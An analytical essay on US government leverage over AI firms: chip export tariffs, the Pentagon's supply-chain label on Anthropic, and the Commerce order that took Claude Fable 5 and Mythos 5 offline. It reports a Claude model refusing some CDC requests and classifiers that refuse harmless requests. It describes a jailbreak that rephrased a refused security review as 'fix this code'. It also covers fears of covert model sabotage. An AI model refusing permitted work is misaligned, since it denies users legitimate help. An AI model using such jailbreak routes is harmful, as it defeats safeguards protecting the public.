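The United States collects its share of chip exports through a tariff on imports. This works because factories in Taiwan make the chips, while the new licence policy covers only exports from the United States, after an independent American laboratory has tested samples there. A chip going from Taiwan to a Chinese data centre therefore has to pass through the United States, where the importer pays the tariff. The test checks that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter stated, but it also gives the government a way to collect the money.

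The tariff fits poorly with section 232. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) presents it as a national security measure, but taxing chips that soon leave the country does little to reduce American dependence on foreign ones. Bloomberg more plainly called it "Part of Nvidia Deal" in a headline cited in Clifford's *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (2026).

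### Chips in the talks with China

Officials also used the controls as leverage against China. When H20 sales resumed in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of an agreement over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a negotiating chip. Officials may still have imposed it in April out of sincere worry about supercomputers, then found by June that they could get something for lifting it. An outsider cannot easily tell that apart from a restriction imposed for bargaining from the start.

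Some controls stayed in place despite the bargaining. In the autumn of 2025 the president refused to allow sales of the B30A to China, although the chip had come up in the trade negotiations. It had about half the performance of Nvidia's best model at the time.

The controls also gave the United States less leverage than it may have expected, because China could decline the goods. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first deliveries the following month under its own import licences. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent had American permission for up to 100,000 chips each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach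 China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

As of December 2026, the rules for exports to China are broadly as follows.

| Type of chip | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below the 2023 limits | Usually no licence, unless officials send a letter |
| Above those limits, but with TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions; 25 percent tariff on the H200 and MI325X |
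| More powerful | Presumption of denial |

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

### Whether a payment can answer a security risk

The administration defends the H200 policy largely on economic grounds. The president said it would support jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said export controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". There is also a security argument for selling. If China is going to have good chips anyway, the United States may be better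 off with Chinese developers depending on American ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long complained that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, Fortune (2025) reports.

IFP rejected that reasoning in December 2025. It estimated that China would make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese products. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China that year. With unlimited H200 sales, that advantage could fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

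The cap on shipments and the priority for American orders partly address this objection. IFP also expected strong Chinese demand for the H200, but James reports that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market by August 2026, which fits Huang's account better.

Neither argument explains the 25 percent tariff. If the H200 is safe to sell under the licence conditions, there is no security reason for the tariff. If it is not safe, the tariff does not make it safer, because a Chinese military laboratory can do the same things with the chip either way.

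The best defence I can construct is that the charge works like a carbon tax. It makes the chips more expensive, so China buys fewer, and it compensates the American public for the remaining risk. That could make sense for a small, measurable harm. The rate should then depend on the harm, but the same 25 percent applies whether the buyer runs a shopping site or works for the army. The sequence of 20, 15 and 25 percent looks more like haggling than an estimate of risk. A share of the revenue also gives the government a reason to approve more sales.

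The objection is stronger for a halted training run. If officials believe that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, taking a share of the developer's revenue does not reduce that danger. The chip controls drifted toward permitting sales, whereas people who worry about a stop power usually imagine a government that stops too much. A stop power that officials can trade away could fail to protect the public on the rare occasion when the danger is real.

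### What the thresholds restrained

The role of American technological leadership in the controls changed. Officials could argue with some force that this wasn't drift, because the 2018 act treats such leadership as part of national security. But in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security described leadership as something the controls should avoid harming while they slowed China's military, and by 2026 it was the reason for allowing the chips to be exported.

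The thresholds did restrain officials for a while. Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until April 2025, and officials who objected had to act openly enough that the company reported it to investors. The change of policy was also easy to see, because the thresholds were public and anyone with a data sheet could work out that the H200 far exceeded the old limits.

But the government did not keep to these thresholds when it wanted something else. It used a letter to stop exports of the H20, which fell below them. For the H200, the president announced the deal first, and the government set the new limit of 21,000 five weeks later, giving the two chips from the deal as examples.

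Officials now make the important decisions about chips above the old limits through licensing, which is mostly secret. The 2018 act generally requires them to keep licence information confidential, partly to protect business secrets. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman in the House of Representatives, used an exception to publish some of it. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and officials had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

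That month The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Kessler may only have wanted to clear a backlog, so the pressure doesn't prove favouritism, but outsiders have little means of checking. Fotak and colleagues could test the China tariff exemptions for political bias because officials had posted thousands of applications and decisions. Outsiders would need comparable records to run the same test on chip licences.

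So precise thresholds seem to have moved much of the discretion into licensing. A limit of 10²⁴ operations in an AI law would likewise determine which developers needed permission, but not what officials could demand in return. A legislature could ban payments for permission, though the chip case suggests the ban would have to be broad. The 2018 act already forbade licence fees, but the government still collected its share through a tariff under a different law.

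## The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label on Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that label to keep compromised suppliers out of military computer systems. The department applied it to Anthropic because the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

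The label works in a similar way to a stop power. An official makes a finding about national security that can cost a company billions of dollars, and judges hesitate to question it. The label is not itself a stop power, though, since Anthropic could go on training and releasing models.

### What the two procurement laws require

The Pentagon relied on two laws. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from a defence bill for 2011, when Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system.

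Before excluding a supplier, the secretary of defense must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the law does not require advance notice to the supplier, presumably because Congress was thinking of foreign enemies. The exclusion applies only to equipment and services for national security systems, and gives the secretary no authority over other agencies or over what contractors buy for their own use.

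The other law, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of supply chain risk is broader, because the threat can come from "any person", not just an adversary. A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but the secretary can act first if national security urgently requires it. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that challenges to a section 3252 label follow a different route, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

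### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always ruled out the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not object at the time. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. The Pentagon considered the restrictions unnecessary because military policy and legislation already covered these matters, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.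 Two rivals, OpenAI and xAI, accepted the Pentagon's terms.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic did not agree by then, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

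At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, afterwards wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. The memo was the only analysis behind the section 3252 label, although the regulations called for an analysis from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic received letters under both laws on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

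### The usage limits as an operational risk

The government's case starts from the reasonable premise that a military planning an operation around a tool has to know the tool will work. Michael's memo argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto". By his account, Anthropic said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. He also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Michael inferred from this that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a fight.

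That fear was mistaken. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic could train a future model to avoid certain tasks and that the Pentagon might not notice.

This version of the argument is stronger because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, and Anthropic openly trains its models to follow values it has chosen. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with no malice involved. A general could sensibly prefer a supplier with fewer scruples about military work. But the Pentagon was always free to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The risk of a reluctant supplier explains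 why the Pentagon might drop Claude, but not why every defence contractor should have to cut ties with Anthropic.

### The ruling for Anthropic in California

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. It claimed that the government was punishing it for public statements protected by the First Amendment. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, blocking the measures before her until she could decide the case. She wrote that the reasons given for the label were probably "pretextual" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). She also wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*).

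In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin went further and held that the measures were unlawful retaliation. She cited Hegseth's post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and the complaint in the memo that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this argument because the limits had been in place for two years without trouble and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

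She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving the company no notice, without showing any urgency that would excuse this. With notice, Anthropic could easily have corrected the technical mistake in Michael's memo.

Lin read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier's open argument about contract terms. Hegseth had stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His six identical letters to congressional committees lacked the discussion that the law requires. The government conceded that no statute allowed his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

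### The ruling for the Pentagon in Washington

On 8 April, by contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 label while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They thought it would be worse for judges to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

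On 25 September the panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

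The different statutes explain part of the split, because it is easier to show that "any person" might manipulate a product than to show that an American company is an adversary. But the same Constitution applies in both courts, and the majority in Washington found no violation of that either. The two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about retaliation from much the same events.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for taking the meanings of key terms from a dictionary when Congress's statements suggest that it had other threats in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*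 (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case.

| Measure | Legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
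|---|---|---|
| President's order to all federal agencies | None cited | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Label under section 3252 | 2011 defence act | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Label under section 4713 | 2018 supply chain act | Lawful, according to the D.C. Circuit; rehearing request pending |

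Anthropic won on three of the four measures but lost the Pentagon as a customer. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

### A security finding as a bargaining tool

Hegseth's ultimatum made a security finding depend on a contract negotiation, but a signature from Amodei would not have removed a real danger of sabotage. The government's own lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. A company willing to accept the Pentagon's terms has less reason to sabotage its systems, but a real saboteur would have accepted them too. Hegseth's alternative threat, to force Anthropic to supply its software, makes the security rationale even harder to believe, because the Pentagon would hardly want software from a suspected saboteur.

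Anthropic estimated that the full set of threatened measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express concern. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

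Much of this pressure had no basis in law. The government's lawyers told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But Hegseth had publicly announced the opposite and never withdrew the statement. A cautious company will not risk its defence contracts on a lawyer's view that the secretary exceeded his authority. So precise limits in a statute may do little to restrain an official who can frighten customers by announcing restrictions the statute doesn't allow.

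The label seems to have failed as leverage over Anthropic, since the company kept its two restrictions. Its effect on other companies is harder to measure, because a company that quietly softens its terms to avoid a fight leaves no court record. Trade associations did tell Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The hostility toward Anthropic also continued, with Hegseth publicly celebrating a separate export-control order against the company in June, according to Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic and calls the label "legally dubious".

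Lin could identify a motive largely because the president and Hegseth had posted it online. If Hegseth had said nothing in public, waited a month and signed a memo that discussed only the opacity of AI models, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case. An official using an AI stop power as a pretext could do the same, and would probably have a longer and more technical file to cite.

### How quickly the courts acted

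The California injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the president's post. That is fast for a federal court, although Lin's order (2026) took effect seven days later. Even in that time, contractors had begun looking for ways to stop relying on Claude.

The judges in Washington agreed to speed up the case, but their decision came 200 days after Anthropic's petition. The Pentagon had originally given its units 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products, so that period ended before the court ruled on whether the label was lawful.

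Whether a developer that cannot recover lost training time faced a halt of one month or 200 days would depend mostly on whether a court suspended the order at the start. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's label because it gave more weight to a claimed military need than to one company's losses. A government halting a training run would claim a larger danger than the Pentagon did, and the developer's loss would still be mainly financial, so a court following the same reasoning would probably leave the halt in place.

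## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

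The order came closer to a stop power than the Pentagon's supply-chain label, which made Anthropic lose customers but left its products on sale. But the order only stopped access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could keep training new models, and its older ones stayed available.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters and other defences to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

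In the weeks before the launch, American and British government testers had helped Anthropic look for ways around Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had then approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed after a 24-hour scramble (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

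Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, the same instrument Commerce had used to stop chip sales to China. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both models were off by midnight. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a suit against the order.

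### Why a ban on foreigners affected everyone

The order covered anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including a customer in Paris, a Canadian programmer on a work visa in California, and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had never needed to know its users' nationality. R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that people can open an account with little more than an email address and hide their location with ordinary software. Even a perfect block on foreign internet connections would have missed the foreigners living in the United States.

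Officials may not have intended a worldwide shutdown, although it was easy to foresee. The text of the order was much narrower than its effect. A power to restrict foreign access will also affect the domestic market if the company cannot separate foreign from domestic users by the deadline, and a legislator reading the power could reasonably miss this.

The shutdown also affected allied governments. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them. A week earlier, in a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump had told American security agencies to make sure that no vendor could disable an AI system the military depends on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the government had now made Anthropic cut off other countries in this way.

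The order came closest to restricting research by barring access for Anthropic's foreign employees, so foreign researchers there could no longer use the company's best models in their work. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said this plausibly made the order the first regulation of recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors), though by accident. But the order did not limit computing power or forbid any training run, and American employees could continue their work.

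### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the most detailed defence of the order and said he had talked to people inside and outside the government. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted Sacks's statement point by point. Anthropic gave its version on the evening of the order, in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and added to it later.

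| | Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | It exposed the hacking abilities of Mythos, a "cyber weapon", to people who should not have them | It found a few minor flaws that experts already knew about and that other public models could find |
| Before the order | The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence, set a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely asked for cooperation |
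| The order itself | A reluctant response to a company that put its product ahead of safety | Probably a misunderstanding, and out of proportion to a narrow jailbreak |

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether Amodei refused a reasonable request. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration contacted the company on the Friday, the day of the letter. If that was the first contact, the request, the refusal and the order all happened within a day, and "refused" might mean only that Anthropic argued about the evidence for a few hours.

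What officials asked Anthropic to fix also matters. A developer can usually block one known jailbreak technique in a few days, so Zvi thought the dispute would end quickly if that was all the government wanted. But no AI company knows how to build a useful model that resists every jailbreak, so he thought the dispute could not end if the government wanted a promise that nobody would ever find another technique.

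Both sides may have been partly right on the technical question, because they were assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the Amazon researchers had actually got out of Fable, while Sacks was worried about what someone might get if the safeguards failed more widely. Even if the researchers got little, their success could still raise doubts about the safeguards on more dangerous material.

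There was some reason for that worry. Zvi notes that, according to Anthropic's technical report on Fable, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial jailbreak and was making progress towards a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. But the institute's finding came before the Amazon report and had not led Commerce to act, so it does little to explain why the government needed the model offline that Friday evening.

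### What outsiders could check

Anthropic gave the Amazon research paper privately to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert. The researchers had taken open-source code with known weaknesses, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review it for security problems. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code", which worked, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders make requests like this every day.

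Her account is useful because it describes the method, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and controlled access to the paper. More than 80 other cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on 14 June, only two days after the order, and it is unclear how many had seen the evidence.

On 30 June Anthropic published its own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. The company also disclosed that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from its 12 June statement. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic would have risked being caught if it had made up these results, because outsiders with the code and prompts could repeat the tests. The tests show that this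 jailbreak gave an attacker little, but they don't show how much a better one could give.

The government published much less. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but Rasser puts its staff at about 30. A team that size could probably check one specific claim overnight, especially if it had already tested the model, but could hardly have compared every leading model in that time.

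Six days into the worldwide shutdown, a bipartisan group of four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the names of those who had prepared them. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard. These were the right questions, and members of Congress had to ask them because the order disclosed so little.

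### How the models came back

Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, which had never been public, was initially available again only to a set of American organisations while Anthropic negotiated over access for the rest.

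Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and said it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The company already set its classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it considered the Amazon jailbreak a minor intrusion into that margin. The new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, so the public got a somewhat less useful product in return for a protection that the government thought essential and Anthropic thought barely necessary. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applies to the old safeguards, it undercuts the government's view that the new protection was essential.

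The settlement included more than a repair. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside their evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, and most of it seems useful for safety. But Anthropic made these promises while officials were deciding whether it could sell its main new product.

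Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The full terms of the commitments are secret, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had broken them.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. This would give officials a firmer standard to apply than "national security". But because the scale compares jailbreaks with existing tools, one that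 would have looked alarming a year earlier will score low as public models get better at hacking, even though it could do the same harm.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lawyers at first had to guess at the order's legal basis because the Commerce Department kept the letter secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed the department's power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

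Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of the models reaching such users. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he did not explain what those users would do with the models. A rule about a few hostile countries is also an odd basis for cutting off Canada. The best justification is probably that a Chinese agency could get around a narrower ban by renting access through a company in a friendly country. But the order did nothing to stop that agency from paying an American to type in the questions and forward the answers.

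Whatever the reason for the order, Commerce needed an export to control. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. It is hard to say what Anthropic releases when someone asks Claude a question.

Of the things the order might control, Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the cleanest fit, since they are the technology itself and anyone who has them can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some of those employees might be the people best able to fix the jailbreak. The government had also weakened its own position in May 2025, when the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration rule that had put model weights on the list of controlled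 goods.

Commerce could instead treat the model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If Fable explained how to build one, it would plainly have released that information to the user. This theory addresses the actual danger. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items. Most people use Claude for things like spreadsheets or their children's homework, and it is hard to justify blocking all of that because a few answers might be exports.

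A third theory, that remote access is itself an export, is the only one that would cover the whole order, but it is legally the weakest. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a foreigner's "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Claude user sees an answer on a screen and learns nothing about the weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law does not reach it. The bill is decent evidence but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about what existing law covers.

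The government's strongest reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, then access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can, with a lot of work, recover a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. By the same logic, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat into an export.

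The emergency powers under IEEPA would also have had problems, including the exemption for informational materials. The order had some basis in law, but that basis was weaker for the hundreds of millions of people who lost access than for a handful of employees.

### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the ban applied to them. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that no statute gave Commerce this power and invoked the major questions doctrine, as three justices had against the IEEPA tariffs in February.

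Legion called the harm "existential" and argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records. The court therefore never decided whether remote use of a model is an export, and no other judge has.

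Anthropic did not join the case, although it had sued over the supply-chain label within days. When The Next Web asked about Legion's suit, the company referred to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. It probably had good reason to be polite, since a lawsuit might take months and Lutnick could let the models back online with a letter. Nvidia and AMD had faced a similar choice over the government's share of their chip sales and had also preferred a deal. An official who can grant quick relief can therefore escape judicial review even when the legal basis for an order is doubtful, because the company with the best case has the most to gain from settling.

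### Was the security finding a pretext?

There are several reasons to suspect that Commerce used the jailbreak as an excuse to punish Anthropic, though nobody has proved it. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk three months before the order, and the two were still in court. After the order, Hegseth wrote of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

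Hegseth's comment is weaker evidence of motive than his posts about the supply-chain label, which revealed a motive because he imposed that label himself. Lutnick made the decision here, and we cannot infer his reasons from Hegseth's pleasure at it. A Pentagon request for the order would be more incriminating, but none has become public.

The different treatment of other models is more troubling, though part of it has an innocent explanation. R Street argues that a genuine security rule would also have applied to GPT-5.5, since the same technique works on it. But GPT-5.5 could match Fable's results on this task without having the stronger abilities that Fable's safeguards were holding back. If officials feared that a jailbreak would give users access to Mythos's abilities, they had a reason to worry more about Fable, the only public model built on Mythos. That reason doesn't explain the different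 treatment of any model with comparable abilities.

The jailbreak also explains the ban on Fable 5 better than the ban on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get around, and Anthropic had given it only to organisations it trusted. Officials could have worried that some foreign staff at those organisations would leak access, but that risk already existed on 9 June and was unrelated to what Amazon found.

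Critics also pointed out that the administration was allowing powerful chips to go to China while cutting off British users of an American model, which Ball called baffling. The inconsistency makes it harder to believe that the administration had a careful security policy, but it isn't clear evidence of malice. Different officials may have been dealing with different crises, and the chip deals brought in money.

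Another suspicion is that Amazon acted as a competitor of Anthropic, since it develops its own models. Rasser describes the order as the result of a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, with no independent check. That is a fair criticism of the process, but it is less convincing as an explanation of Amazon's motives. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it would lose money from a long shutdown.

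The government's actions in June, however, roughly matched what Sacks had said. He wrote that officials wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and would then lift the order, and this happened within 18 days. Commerce restored Mythos to vetted users before it restored Fable to the public, which makes sense if the concern was that strangers would use a jailbreak. None of the published commitments required Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon. An administration that wanted revenge would presumably have demanded that or kept the models offline longer.

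Quick relief doesn't settle the question either, since we would also expect it if the order was meant to frighten Anthropic into cooperating. The shutdown hurt the government too, because it angered allies and disrupted American defenders. Overall, a hurried overreaction by officials who already distrusted Anthropic seems more likely than a deliberate pretext. There is much less evidence here than there was for the supply-chain label. A CAISI evaluation dated before the letter, with results for several companies' models, would help considerably in showing which explanation is right.

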